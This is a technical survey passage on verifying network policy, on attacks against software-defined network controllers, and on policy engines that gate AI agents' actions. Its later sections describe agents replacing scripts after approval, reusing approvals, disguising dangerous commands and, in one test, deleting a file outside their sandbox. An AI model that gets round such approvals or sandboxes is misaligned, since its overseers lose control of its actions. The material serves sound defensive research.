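When a network's rules are available as data, software can test them against all possible packets. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats a header of *L* bits as a point in a space of 2^*L* points, and each device as a function that maps sets of points to other sets. A pattern such as 01xx, where x can be 0 or 1, describes a whole set of points.

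Suppose headers have four bits. The first two give the sender, with 01 for guests, and the last two give the destination, with 11 for the payroll server. The policy is that no guest packet may reach payroll. Guests can send any header of the form 01xx. A firewall drops 0111, which leaves 010x and 0110. The next device redirects traffic addressed to a retired server by changing a final 10 to 11. It turns 0110 into 0111, a guest packet addressed to payroll. Working backwards, the analysis identifies 0110 as the header a guest would have to send. Each device does what its administrator intended, and the violation appears only when the software analyzes them together.

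A four-bit header has only sixteen possible values, but real headers have far too many to test one by one, so the method follows sets of headers. Kazemian and colleagues applied it to Stanford's backbone network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. In under ten minutes on a laptop, it found that packets for ten addresses could loop until they reached their hop limit. A separate test took about 13 seconds and confirmed that traffic from the student dormitories to the computer science department obeyed every restriction the administrators had noted in the configuration file. The method works on snapshots, so it misses faults that come and go between them. It also can't determine whether the rules are what the operator wanted.

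The backbone used conventional routers without a central controller, so this kind of analysis does not require central control. Central control mainly makes the analysis fast enough to use before a change takes effect. Kazemian, Chang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* that earlier checkers could not keep up because they first had to collect the state of the whole network. With a central controller, all proposed changes pass through one place.

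In *VeriFlow*, Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013) likewise wanted to catch errors as they arise, but existing tools took seconds to hours, which was too slow. A preliminary paper, also titled *Veriflow*, places a checking layer between the controller and the switches. Suppose switch 1 already sends packets for the file server to switch 2, and a faulty control program now tells switch 2 to send them back to switch 1. The new rule looks harmless by itself, but the two rules together form a loop. A layer that has both rules can detect the loop as the new rule arrives. Khurshid and colleagues report that a check takes hundreds of microseconds per added or deleted rule.

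### Changing the rules while packets are moving

A network can also break its policy while changing from one correct set of rules to another, because its switches do not all change at the same moment. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which an entry switch sends traffic to the Internet through one of three filtering switches, F1, F2 and F3. The policy blocks guests and unknown machines from using SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and allows all other traffic. At first, the entry switch sends traffic from guests and unknown machines to F1, which blocks their SSH packets. It sends student traffic to F2 and faculty traffic to F3, which allow everything.

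When the untrusted traffic grows too heavy for F1, the operator wants F2 to take over the guests and F3 to take the students as well as the faculty. If the entry switch changes first, guests' SSH packets reach F2 before it starts filtering and get through. If F2 changes first, it blocks students who are entitled to use SSH. A safe order is to move the students to F3, wait until their last packets have left F2, turn on F2's filter, and then move the guests. For some other changes, no safe order exists.

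Reitblatt and colleagues solve the general problem with version numbers. Switches at the edge stamp each incoming packet with the number of the current configuration, and each rule applies only to packets stamped with its number. To move from version 1 to version 2, the controller first installs the new rules inside the network, while packets stamped 1 continue to follow the old ones. It then tells the edge switches to stamp new packets with 2. Each packet is therefore handled entirely by the old rules or entirely by the new ones. Changing all the switches at once would not achieve this, because packets already crossing the network would start under the old configuration and finish under the new one.

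They also show, in a proof checked by the software Coq, that if a property of individual packets' paths holds under both configurations, it holds throughout the change. An operator therefore has to verify only the two configurations, not the intermediate states.

The theorem covers only properties of single packets, so an equivalent theorem for payments would not protect a daily total. It also allows anything already under way to finish under the old rules. That is harmless for packets, which cross a network in a fraction of a second, but an agent's task can last for hours. A task carrying the old version number could still pay a vendor that the finance department had since removed. To enforce removals, a company would want each payment checked against the newest vendor list, even if the task then runs under both old and new rules.

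These methods all require someone to write rules in a formal notation. Some operators would like to type requests in plain English and have a language model translate them. Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026), in *NetInspector*, tested whether models detect when such a request conflicts with an existing security policy, for instance when a new permission for a whole department includes a group that an older rule blocks. On a synthetic benchmark of 2,224 samples, fine-tuned models missed 35% to 48% of the conflicts. The models could reason about a conflict when they had the facts, but they often failed to find out which group belonged to which or how the network was connected. A version that had to look up these facts before deciding missed far fewer conflicts. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, and newer ones may do better without this step. Still, a model that writes central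 policy can introduce an error that every switch then enforces.

### A control plane that hands out rules

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran et al., August 2026) applies central policy to agents, with the sidecars acting as the switches. Besides allowing or denying a payment, a sidecar in the invoice system could remove other vendors' account numbers from an email to a supplier, or hold an unusually large payment until the finance director approves it.

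Their control plane "does not participate in runtime decision making", unlike Ethane's controller, which decides how to handle the first packet of every flow. Any computer on an Ethane network can therefore make the controller process its packets, and attackers of software-defined networks later exploited such channels. An agent in the newer design has less opportunity to send anything to the control plane, but the decisions move into the sidecars. While an Ethane switch looks up a header in a table, a sidecar contains a classifier that sorts requests by risk, an engine for fixed rules, and a second engine for requests that depend on context. The sidecar is a much larger piece of software to trust, and the company needs one for every agent.

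The problem of mixed rules also occurs with agents. Suppose the company moves the job of removing account numbers from the reader's sidecar to the payment agent's. If the reader's sidecar stops filtering before the payment agent's starts, some messages go out unfiltered, as the guests' SSH packets did.

For decisions that depend on context, Tran and colleagues use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Each norm specifies the roles of the sender and recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. They want to turn these norms into a function that takes the sender, the recipient, the task and the labels on the data, and runs at every hop between agents. They argue that fixed rules and context are both necessary. Fixed rules can keep an agent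 away from an unapproved recipient, but they don't stop it from telling an approved one too much. Norms in a prompt depend on the agent to enforce them against itself.

The paper is not entirely consistent about how far this removes the model from enforcement. It criticises earlier defences for relying on a model to apply norms, which makes the outcome probabilistic, but its own sidecars also use models to judge requests that depend on context.

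This is a proposed design, and Tran and colleagues report no implementation, measurements or trial attacks. They call it a reference design and list several open problems besides the manipulated context they already concede:

- The sidecar filters what an agent sends but not what it receives, so a malicious invoice still reaches the model. Filtering incoming text is harder because the sender controls the information needed to judge it, and can hide or fake it.
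- Once data has left the company, the sidecars have no control over what an outside service does with it.
- Fixed rules work well if the company can list its agents and their interactions in advance. In practice, agents start sub-agents and call new tools while they run.
- Each agent declares its role and trust level when it starts, and the control plane derives its permissions from them. These may change during a task, and checking them continually costs time.

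The last of these also raises a question of identity. In Ethane, an administrator registered each computer beforehand, and the computer then had to identify itself. An agent could gain permissions it shouldn't have by declaring a more privileged role, so something other than the agent has to verify the declaration. Tran and colleagues require a trusted authority to issue capabilities, but that only helps if the authority has the agent's correct role.

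### The end-to-end objection

The proposal seems to conflict with the end-to-end argument, one of the best-known principles of network design. Saltzer, who also helped formulate the principle of complete mediation, published the argument with Reed and Clark in 1984. Engineers often summarise it as "keep the network dumb", meaning that functions belong in the computers at the ends of a connection. By that standard, the agent should protect against leaks because it has access to the task and the conversation, and the network should only deliver messages.

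Tran and colleagues reply that the summary oversimplifies the argument. By their account, the argument places a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can carry it out correctly and completely. An agent that an attacker can manipulate fails this test because it can't be relied on to block its own leaks. They argue that a sidecar outside the agent can do the whole job, since it sees every outgoing message and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

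The reply is convincing for rules about destinations but overstated for rules about meaning. If the bank accepts requests only through the sidecar, the sidecar can completely enforce "no payment to an unlisted account", and a check inside the agent would add nothing. But whether an email says more than its recipient should learn depends on the task, the earlier conversation and the purpose of the message. The sidecar has to get much of this context from the agent, which an attacker may have manipulated, so neither can reliably enforce such a rule alone.

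The bank and the finance director are also endpoints. The bank could refuse payments above a limit the company has set with it, and the finance director could confirm a new account number by telephone. The end-to-end argument supports keeping such checks even with a perfect sidecar, because these endpoints have information that no one can get by observing the messages.

### Packets compared with agents' actions

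The network methods work because they can usually ignore a packet's content. Kazemian and colleagues leave it out of their model because they assume that it does not affect how the network handles the packet. If a device does read the content, as an intrusion detector does, *L* has to grow to the length of the whole packet.

Some tool calls resemble packet headers. A call to the bank tool has an account number and an amount, and the rules refer only to those fields and a running total. Before an agent makes any payments, software can check whether the rules allow any payment that the company wants to forbid. An email also has a recipient field, but a rule against telling suppliers about salaries concerns the body. Although the body is a string of bits, as a header is, nobody can write down the bit pattern shared by all messages that reveal a salary. "She earns 42,000" may break the rule,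 and so may "she earns twice what Bob does", but only if the recipient knows Bob's salary.

Networks have a mild form of the same problem, since a port number doesn't guarantee what a packet contains. Ethane used an application-aware proxy as a stopgap, and the context engine in a sidecar has a similar role. Rules for agents need such a component more often. Stanford could express most of its policy in terms of users, machines and protocols, but much of what people want from an assistant with access to email concerns what the assistant says.

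The devices on the path differ as well. Header space analysis needs a function for each device that gives its output for every input. An engineer can write one for a switch or a redirecting device, but nobody can write one for a language model. A cautious analyst can instead assume that anything a model reads can influence anything it is allowed to send. This makes the analysis possible again, but it then flags almost every useful system. In the invoice system, it would report that a stranger can influence payments, which must be true for the company to pay its bills. The analysis can still show which fixed checks are on the path, in this case the vendor list and the daily limit.

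Relaying was an exception in Ethane, because a computer would pass A's messages to C only if it was compromised or colluding. Agents relay information as part of their normal work. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential contracts reports to an orchestrator, which instructs another agent that writes to suppliers. Every hop is permitted, and each agent rewrites what it received, so the forbidden content may get through in words that appear in no contract. The function that Tran and colleagues want to run at every hop is meant to catch this using labels that travel with the data. But after a model has paraphrased a contract, the sidecar must either label everything the model writes afterwards, which blocks harmless messages, or have another model judge whether the paraphrase is still confidential.

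SANE's short, strict rules also depended on machines that used the same few services every day. An agent that only pays invoices works this way, so a company can allow it two or three destinations and deny everything else. A general assistant does not, because people value it for finding websites or tools nobody thought of in advance. The company can allow it a wide range of destinations, which weakens the rules, or have a person approve each new one, which slows the work.

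## Attacks that crossed between the planes in software-defined networks

Ethane's controller examined the first packet of every new flow, as did the controllers in many later software-defined networks. Although the control and data planes in these networks have separate functions, any computer that can send a packet can make the controller do work. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers exploited this to overload controllers, corrupt their maps of the network and send traffic around firewalls. In one case, they took over a test cloud from a single virtual machine.

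### How a packet reaches the controller

When a packet matches none of a switch's rules, the most common default is to send it to the controller, according to Shaghaghi, Kaafar and colleagues (2018) in *Software-Defined Network (SDN) Data Plane Security*. The controller passes each such packet as an event to its applications, which are programs for jobs such as choosing routes, locating machines and balancing load. An application may respond by updating the controller's records, installing rules in several switches, or telling a switch to forward the packet.

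These applications have authority over the whole network, but the packet may come from anyone. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (Diouf, Ouya and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review later extended to 2026, calls attacks through this channel cross-plane attacks. An attacker who controls one computer can craft packets that lead the controller to change its rules, without breaking into the controller.

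The fixed format of packets doesn't prevent this. The controller uses the sender's address in the header to work out where a machine is, so that address can affect a forwarding rule.

### Flooding the controller

The simplest attack is to send many packets that each look like the start of a new flow. *AVANT-GUARD* (Shin, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect on a small network with one switch, one controller, a web server and an ordinary client. The client normally loaded a page in 0.39 seconds, but it got no response when an attacker made 1,000 connection attempts per second. In another test, with ten clients, almost none of their requests reached the server once the attack exceeded 100 packets per second.

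That threshold reflects the equipment, which included a software switch on an ordinary PC. Ethane's controller had handled far more, and Shaghaghi and colleagues give a figure of up to 12 million flows per second for a later controller. But a faster controller only increases the number of packets an attacker needs. The switches can also run out of memory for packets waiting for a decision.

AVANT-GUARD repairs this by moving one task back into the switch. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, opens each connection with an exchange of three messages. Attackers who flood a network often send only the first, with a forged return address. The modified switch answers that message itself and contacts the controller only if the sender completes the exchange. The switch doesn't have to remember unfinished attempts because its answer includes a number, computed from the packet's addresses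 and ports, that a genuine sender returns. If the controller approves the connection, the switch opens a second one to the server and joins the two.

With this change, the client loaded the page in 0.40 seconds during the attack, about 2% longer than on the unmodified network at rest, and all requests from the ten clients arrived. An attacker with many real machines can still complete the exchange on each one. For web traffic, where the client has to send data first, the switch can wait for that data before it contacts the controller. But the method relies on how TCP connections open, so it doesn't stop floods of other kinds of packet. It also makes the switches more complicated, which Shin and colleagues accept in order to keep the network running.

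Saturation doesn't break any of the five premises behind the guarantee. If the switches drop packets that match no rule, nothing forbidden gets through. Permitted connections fail too, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether they succeed.

### False reports about the network

The controller builds its map of the network partly from packets that attackers can influence. To find the links between switches, it sends each switch a probe, which the switch broadcasts from all its ports. A neighbouring switch returns the probe to the controller, along with the number of the port where it arrived. The controller records a link between the sending and receiving ports. To locate computers, it reads the sender's address on packets that match none of a switch's forwarding rules and records the port they came from.

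*Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks*, by Skowyra, Xu and colleagues, describes two attacks on this process that Hong and colleagues had published in 2015. In link fabrication, the attacker captures a probe in one part of the network and resends it in another. The controller records a link that doesn't exist and may route traffic over it, through the attacker's machines. In host-location hijacking, the attacker sends a packet under the address of, say, a file server. The controller records that the server has moved and redirects its traffic to the attacker. Neither attack needs a software bug or access to the control channel. Diouf and colleagues report that the services that track computers and links accepted such messages without validation in eight controllers.

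Hong and colleagues also proposed a fix, TopoGuard, which signs the probes so that an attacker can't forge one. Since an attacker can still relay a genuine probe, TopoGuard also labels each port as leading to a switch or to a computer, and raises an alarm if a probe comes in through a computer's port. When a computer appears to move, TopoGuard checks that its old port went down beforehand and that the computer no longer answers there.

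Skowyra and colleagues got past both checks. TopoGuard cleared a port's label whenever the port went down, because an operator might have unplugged a computer to connect a switch instead. An attacker could trigger this by turning off a network interface for as little as 16 milliseconds. The check on moves failed when the victim really was moving, because the victim had left its old port, as the check required. Cloud providers move virtual machines between servers, which typically takes a machine offline for a matter of seconds. In the tests, the controller accepted the attacker as the victim an average of 549 milliseconds after the victim went offline.

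The alarm came only when the victim returned. By then, two machines were using the same address, and the controller had no way to identify the genuine one. Automatic isolation would not have solved this, because an attacker could trigger it to cut other people's machines off the network.

The extended version, TopoGuard+, raises an alarm if a port goes down during a probe. It also measures how long each probe takes, because relaying one adds a delay. Probes over real links in the test network took about 5 milliseconds. In one recorded alarm, a probe over a fake link took 22 milliseconds, above the threshold of 14. The system detected every fake link in the test. Skowyra and colleagues assume that attackers don't have special relay hardware, which would make detection less reliable. To prevent address theft, they recommend cryptographically binding each machine to its address. Ordinary network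 logins don't do this, because they establish that a device may connect but not which address it may use.

### False facts from another application

False facts can also come from inside the control plane. A controller often runs applications by several developers, and these applications share a store of data about the network. Suppose a monitoring application may update the recorded locations of machines but may not install forwarding rules. If it enters a false location for the payroll server, the routing application, which may install rules, sends payroll traffic to that location. The monitoring application has in effect chosen a route, although neither application has exceeded its permissions.

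Ujcich and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2018 and called it cross-app poisoning. Diouf and colleagues explain that permission systems miss it if they don't track how information flows between applications. Relaying left a similar gap in Ethane.

The main fix is information-flow control, which labels data by its origin and uses the labels to restrict which actions the data can trigger. One version, ProvSDN, assumes a single controller and a single sequence of processing steps in the switches, so it doesn't yet suit larger networks with several controllers. Recording where data came from also takes time. PicoSDN, which keeps such a record for investigating attacks, adds 7 to 21 milliseconds to each new forwarding rule, several times as long as Ethane's controller took to handle a whole request. Developers could also run each application as a separate process so that one application's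 crash doesn't bring down the others, but this would require a significant redesign of ONOS, a widely used open-source controller.

### The controller as a way around the firewall

An attacker can also route traffic through the controller. In *Outsmarting Network Security with SDN Teleportation*, Thimmaraju, Schiff and Schmid (2016) built a test network in which a firewall between two switches blocked all traffic between the computers on either side. A computer on the left sent a packet to one on the right. The switch on the left had no matching rule, so it sent the packet to the controller, which was running ONOS. The controller had a record of the recipient's location and passed the packet to the switch on the right with an instruction to deliver it. The packet arrived and a reply came back with the firewall still in place.

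The two switches and the controller were all working as designed. After delivering the packet, the controller installed rules for the two computers, so their later packets took the ordinary route and reached the firewall. But if the sender changed its address, its next packet counted as a new flow and went through the controller again.

This channel carried up to 40 megabits per second with little loss, which is fast enough to steal files. At around 10 megabits per second, the extra load on the controller was moderate, and Thimmaraju and colleagues expect that it could go unnoticed. Above 50, the load on the controller's processor would reveal the attack. The channel also worked between two parts of a network connected only by their shared controller.

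A checker that models only the switches, their rules and the links between them would miss the path through the controller and report that the firewall separates the two sides. Security tools for controllers mostly inspected the rules a controller installed, so they could miss an attack that succeeded before any rule existed. Application permissions didn't help either, because the application that forwards packets needs permission to send them out. Encrypting the control channel, though otherwise sensible, hid the traffic from intrusion detectors.

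Malicious switches can signal to each other without forwarding any packets. For example, two switches can try to connect to the controller under the same identity. The ONOS controller refuses the second, which reveals that the first is connected. Two compromised switches could find each other this way before starting a larger attack. Filtering forwarded packets would not prevent this, because the signal is the controller's response.

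Thimmaraju and colleagues suggest matching each packet that enters the controller with the packet that leaves it, and applying the security policy to the pair. When the policy requires a firewall, they would send the controller's outgoing packets through it too. They also recommend that controllers log suspicious events, such as an address that keeps moving. They did not build or test these fixes. The attack violates the assumption that every protected action passes through the monitor, and a similar path may exist wherever agents share an orchestrator that passes on their text.

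### From one rented machine to the other servers

A cloud provider runs many customers' virtual machines on each physical server. A virtual switch, which is a program on that server, connects them to each other and to the network. In 2018, Thimmaraju, Shastry and colleagues, in *Taking Control of SDN-based Cloud Systems via the Data Plane*, showed that a flaw in such a switch could give an attacker an entire cloud. They studied Open vSwitch, the default in the cloud platform OpenStack, and found several flaws with an off-the-shelf tool that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. With one of them, a malformed packet from a rented virtual machine was enough to take over the server underneath. They attribute the extent of the damage to four design decisions:

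- The virtual switch runs on the same server as the software that hosts the virtual machines, partly with full administrator rights. An attacker who controls the switch therefore controls the server and everything on it.
- Every switch can communicate directly with the central controller, usually over a management network that the operator trusts and doesn't monitor for intrusions.
- A single parser reads the headers of many protocols. The flaw was in code that read a whole stack of labels, although the standard requires a switch to read only the top one.
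- The switch takes packets straight from customers' machines, typically without any filter in between.

From the first server, the attack used the same flaw to reach the controller's server, and from there it could spread to the rest. In a laboratory cloud, the attack took less than 20 seconds to reach the controller, including 12 seconds of deliberate waiting. Thimmaraju and colleagues conclude that an attacker could take over a standard cloud in under two minutes, because the controller can reach all the other servers at the same time. Their laboratory had only one controller and one server for customers' machines, so the paper's claim about hundreds of servers is an extrapolation.

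Virtual switches have become more complex than the deliberately simple switches in SANE. Many now also work as routers, firewalls and load balancers, and the number of protocols they parse has grown steadily. Anderson required that a monitor can be analysed and tested completely, which is harder the more a switch does.

The developers of Open vSwitch fixed the reported flaws. Common compiler options would have made this type of flaw much harder to exploit, but they were not on by default, presumably because engineers worried about speed. The researchers found that the options reduced throughput by roughly 4% to 15% and increased delay by 1% to 5%, but only for packets that needed the switch's slower path, not for those that matched a cached rule. Protecting the operating system's kernel reduced performance more. The switch then began to lose packets on the fast path at 350,000 packets per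 second instead of 690,000.

These measures make individual flaws less dangerous but leave the four design decisions in place. Thimmaraju and colleagues therefore also propose moving the virtual switch into its own virtual machine, with restricted access to the hardware, and checking regularly that nobody has altered its software. A firewall on the control channel could allow only well-formed control messages. This is easier than filtering ordinary traffic because switches need to communicate only with the controller and use few protocols.

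### Comparison with conventional networks

Several of these weaknesses are older than SDN. *A Framework and Comparative Analysis of Control Plane Security* (Abdou, van Oorschot and Wan, 2017) compared SDN with conventional networks that provide the same services and face the same attackers, and found similar but not identical weaknesses. A conventional switch also learns where computers are from the sender's address on their packets, so an attacker can hijack traffic by sending packets with a false address. In networks whose switches elect a "root" to prevent loops, an attacker can send a false message that makes their own machine the root, so that nearly all traffic passes through it. Many studies of SDN security leave out this comparison and often assume a simpler network than any company would run.

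Conventional networks and SDN differ mainly in their defences against these attacks. Operators of conventional networks drop control messages that arrive through ports meant for ordinary computers, which Abdou and colleagues regard as arguably the primary protection. This filtering works less well in SDN, because it may block the controller's own messages if the operator doesn't know in advance which port leads to the controller. It also doesn't help against saturation, because the attacker sends ordinary packets, and blocking those would cut off legitimate users. Abdou and colleagues favour several cooperating controllers that check reports for consistency, so that one false report doesn't decide the route.

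Their comparison concerns "pure" SDN, in which switches have no control functions of their own. Industry mostly uses hybrids, whose devices keep some control functions and also accept instructions from a controller. An attack on a pure OpenFlow network may therefore work differently, or not at all, on a hybrid network. But centralization increases the damage when an attack reaches the controller.

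### How common the attacks are, and what remains unsolved

The research literature doesn't establish how often these attacks happen in real networks. Diouf and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and acknowledge that their counts reflect where researchers have worked, not how many deployed systems are vulnerable. They sort the attacks into fifteen patterns. Five start in applications, including cross-app poisoning, and four target the controller directly, including saturation. Three use the interfaces between components. The remaining three start in the data plane: running code on a switch, false reports of traffic load, and topology poisoning.

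Of the 122 studies, 72 deal mainly with the controller and only 13 with the data plane. Controllers are easier to experiment on, and researchers had tools for them earlier, so the small number of data-plane studies doesn't mean that the data plane is safer. Permission systems and encrypted channels are well developed, but there are still few defences against attacks from the data plane. The developers of one permission system also found that existing ones couldn't effectively stop the attacks they tried.

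Compromised switches remain an unsolved problem for central policy. An attacker on a programmable switch can edit its tables or loaded program, and the checks researchers have tried detect such edits only some of the time. A compromised switch can also accept a rule from the controller and then not apply it, so the controller's policy would look correct while the switch let forbidden packets through. None of the ten studies on detecting attacks at runtime or investigating them afterwards covers the data plane.

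Most testing tools examine one plane at a time, so they can miss defects that involve both. Chimera, a tool that tests the planes together, found seven defects in 2025. All seven required input through the control plane, and two appeared only when Chimera supplied input to both planes. Many of the weaknesses in the review are errors of design or logic, such as a missing permission check, rather than memory errors. Memory-safe programming languages would have prevented the Open vSwitch flaw but would not stop topology poisoning.

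The table compares the five main attacks. Here the protected action is delivering a packet, and the monitor consists of the controller's policy and the switches that enforce it.

| Attack | Direction | Premise it broke | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller saturation | From the data plane to the controller | None: permitted traffic stops, but nothing forbidden passes | The switch contacts the controller only after the sender completes the opening exchange |
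| Topology poisoning | From the data plane to the controller's map, then into the switches' rules | 4 (the facts are true) | Checks on ports, moves and link delays; cryptographic binding of addresses to machines |
| Cross-app poisoning | From one application to another through shared data, then into the switches' rules | 4, and also 5 (the rules express what people want), because permissions ignore indirect influence | Information-flow control between applications |
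| Teleportation | From the data plane through the controller and back to the data plane | 1 (every protected action passes the monitor) | Proposed: apply the policy to packets that the controller passes on, and send them through the firewall |
| Virtual switch takeover | From a rented machine to its server, then to the controller and the other servers | 2 (nobody under the rules can alter the monitor) | Corrected parser and compiler protections; proposed: an isolated switch and a firewall on the control channel |

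## Policy engines: how an agent's action is allowed or refused

Ethane's controller decided whether to allow a connection, and the switches carried out its decision. Companies divide control over access to files, databases and payments in the same way. In XACML, a language for access rules that the standards body OASIS published in 2003, the two parts are the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The enforcement point intercepts a request and describes it to the decision point, which checks the description against the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then acts on that decision, and the decision point never handles the file or the money itself.

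The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), its guidance for networks that don't trust a device just because it is inside the building. NIST puts the decision point in the control plane, ordinary traffic in the data plane, and the enforcement point on the path between the user and the resource.

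In the invoice system, the gateway has so far held both the bank credentials and the rules. If the company moves the rules to a separate policy engine, the finance department can maintain one set for the bank, the email server and the contract archive, and the engine can be small enough to verify. But the engine has only the information the gateway sends, so premise 4 (the facts are true) now depends on how the gateway describes each payment.

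### One payment, from request to log entry

Two widely used engines are Open Policy Agent, which takes a request as structured data and evaluates rules in a language called Rego, and Cedar, which comes from Amazon Web Services. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, describe a Cedar request as having four parts. For the paper supplier's morning bill of $1,200, they would be:

| Part | Value | Where it comes from |
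|---|---|---|
| Principal (who acts) | The payment agent | The agent's login at the gateway |
| Action | Pay | The tool call |
| Resource (what it acts on) | The paper supplier's account | The tool call gives the account number, and the vendor list shows whether the account is on it |
| Context | Amount: $1,200. Paid today: $0 | The tool call gives the amount, and the gateway's records give the total |

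A single Cedar rule can express both the vendor list and the daily limit:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"payments", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.listed && context.paidToday + context.amount <= 5000 };
```

Cedar keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the request has to include the day's total, which the gateway has to keep. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, want to remove this limit for agents.

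The morning bill meets both conditions, so the engine returns allow, and the gateway pays it and raises the total to $1,200. In the afternoon, the $4,000 bill would bring the total to $5,200, so the rule doesn't match. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the company needs no separate rule against exceeding the limit. This default also covers actions nobody thought of, so if a developer gives the agent a new tool for opening bank accounts, the engine refuses every call to it until someone writes a rule permitting it.

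Rules can also conflict. Suppose the company gets into a dispute with the supplier and wants to stop all payments to it:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.inDispute };
```

A $300 bill from this supplier now matches both rules. Cedar refuses it, because one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits, whatever order the rules are in. Adding a forbid rule can therefore never allow a payment that Cedar used to refuse. In Rego, whoever writes the rules decides how permissions and prohibitions combine, which is more flexible but leaves more room for mistakes.

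This protection can fail when evaluating a rule causes an error, because Cedar then skips the rule. If a vendor's record has no dispute field, for example, Cedar skips the forbid rule and the payment may go through. The company can guard against this with a schema, which declares the fields each kind of record has. Cedar checks the rules against the schema beforehand. Vatsa and colleagues also use software to confirm that no request can cause an error.

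The log entry for the afternoon bill might look like this:

```
15:42:07  principal=payments  action=pay  account=paper-supplier
          amount=4000  paidToday=1200
          decision=deny  matched=none  policyVersion=31
```

For the disputed bill, the entry would name the forbid rule. A refusal by default has no rule to name, so an investigator has to work out from the recorded values which condition failed. The entry therefore needs to include the verdict, the values and the version of the rules.

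### Approving the exact action that will run

A policy engine approves a description of an action, but the harm depends on what runs. Suppose the gateway holds an unusually large payment of $4,800 for invoice 2217 until the finance director confirms it. The director sees the right vendor and amount and agrees. If the system records only that invoice 2217 is approved, an agent that can edit the stored payment file could still change the account number before the file goes to the bank.

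To prevent this, the gateway can compute a digest of the complete payment instruction when the director approves it. A digest is a short string calculated from data, and it changes if even one byte of the data changes. The gateway computes the digest again just before sending the payment and stops if the two differ. The approval also has to expire after one use, or the agent could send the same payment twice.

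Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system with approvals like these and found both weaknesses in early versions of it. One version checked a digest of what the agent said it would do, but not of the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for a script and then replace it. In two of seven tests, the replacement script deleted a decoy file. After Jing added a check of the file's bytes, none of the seven replacements ran. In another version, an approval stayed valid after use, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. With single-use approvals, it blocked all of them.

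### The separation-of-duties experiment

Separation of duties is an old accounting principle, under which nobody both proposes and approves a sensitive transaction. Jing applied it to agents that run commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate with 17 rules allows it, denies it or refers it to a human. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, and that it can issue any command and tamper with files after approval but can't change the gate, the rules or the log.

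The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks, to measure how often the system blocks legitimate work
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command
- 31 attacks on approvals, such as changing a file after approval or reusing an old approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing rule file

The disguises exploit the many ways of naming the same thing. An agent can refer to a protected file by its abbreviated name, through a link, or from a Python program instead of a Windows command. Five of the 122 disguised commands could not run at all, so Jing measured attack success on the other 117. Jing tested eight variants of the system, and the main comparison covers six of them:

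| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Structured requests only | 22.2% of 18 cases | 0% |
| Full governance layer | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A structured request has separate fields for the operation and the full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. This variant could receive only 18 of the disguised attacks, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

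The text rules stopped 64 attacks that had succeeded without any checks, and the rest of the governance layer stopped another 15. Separating the roles therefore left 36 attacks, almost a third, still working. The sandbox, a feature of the operating environment that restricts which files a program can change, stopped 27 of those, and Jing warns against crediting the whole reduction to the architecture. The byte check made no difference to disguised commands because it addresses attacks on approvals, where it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

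The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals. The gate allowed agents to write to a temporary folder as well as their workspace, but the sandbox restricted them to the current session's directory. Jing's first figure for false denials was 20.4%, or 11 of 54 tasks. Five of those 11 tasks only read files, and the real sandbox would have allowed them. Excluding them left 6 of 54, which gives the 11.1% figure. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

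These percentages count a request for human confirmation as permission, on the assumption that a lone agent might approve its own request. On that basis, the final version also had a false-allow rate of 23.0%, or 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. The rate would be lower if a careful person answered the requests.

### The attacks that remained

The remaining 7.7% is nine disguised commands out of 117. A simplified model of the sandbox predicted that these nine would get through, but Jing did not observe them succeeding. The main text doesn't list them individually.

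Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, using a relocated copy of the system. The tools or the command shell refused 57, and the approval step refused 4. The agent itself declined to run 5. Another 10 couldn't run in the copied system, 11 ran without effect and 2 were inconclusive. The other 5 had an effect, a success rate of 7.6% among the 66 attacks that tested the sandbox.

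In three of the five results, the agent deleted files inside its own workspace, where it was allowed to make changes. The fourth was unreliable because the agent had created temporary files. Only the fifth was a real escape from the sandbox, because the agent deleted a decoy file on a different drive, outside the workspace, without any warning. The sandbox blocked writing outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. Jing's model included the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it.

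The model also predicted that 5 of the 94 commands would have an effect, but none of them was among the 5 that did. The similar totals of 7.7% and 7.6% are therefore no evidence that the model could predict the sandbox's behavior. A company that used the predictions to decide what to fix would have fixed the wrong cases.

A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. Jing ran 88 commands with the sandbox on and with it off. The sandbox blocked 45 commands that took effect without it, and no command took effect only with the sandbox on. In a first attempt at this test, two commands escaped the copied system and deleted a protected file in the live one, which Jing then restored.

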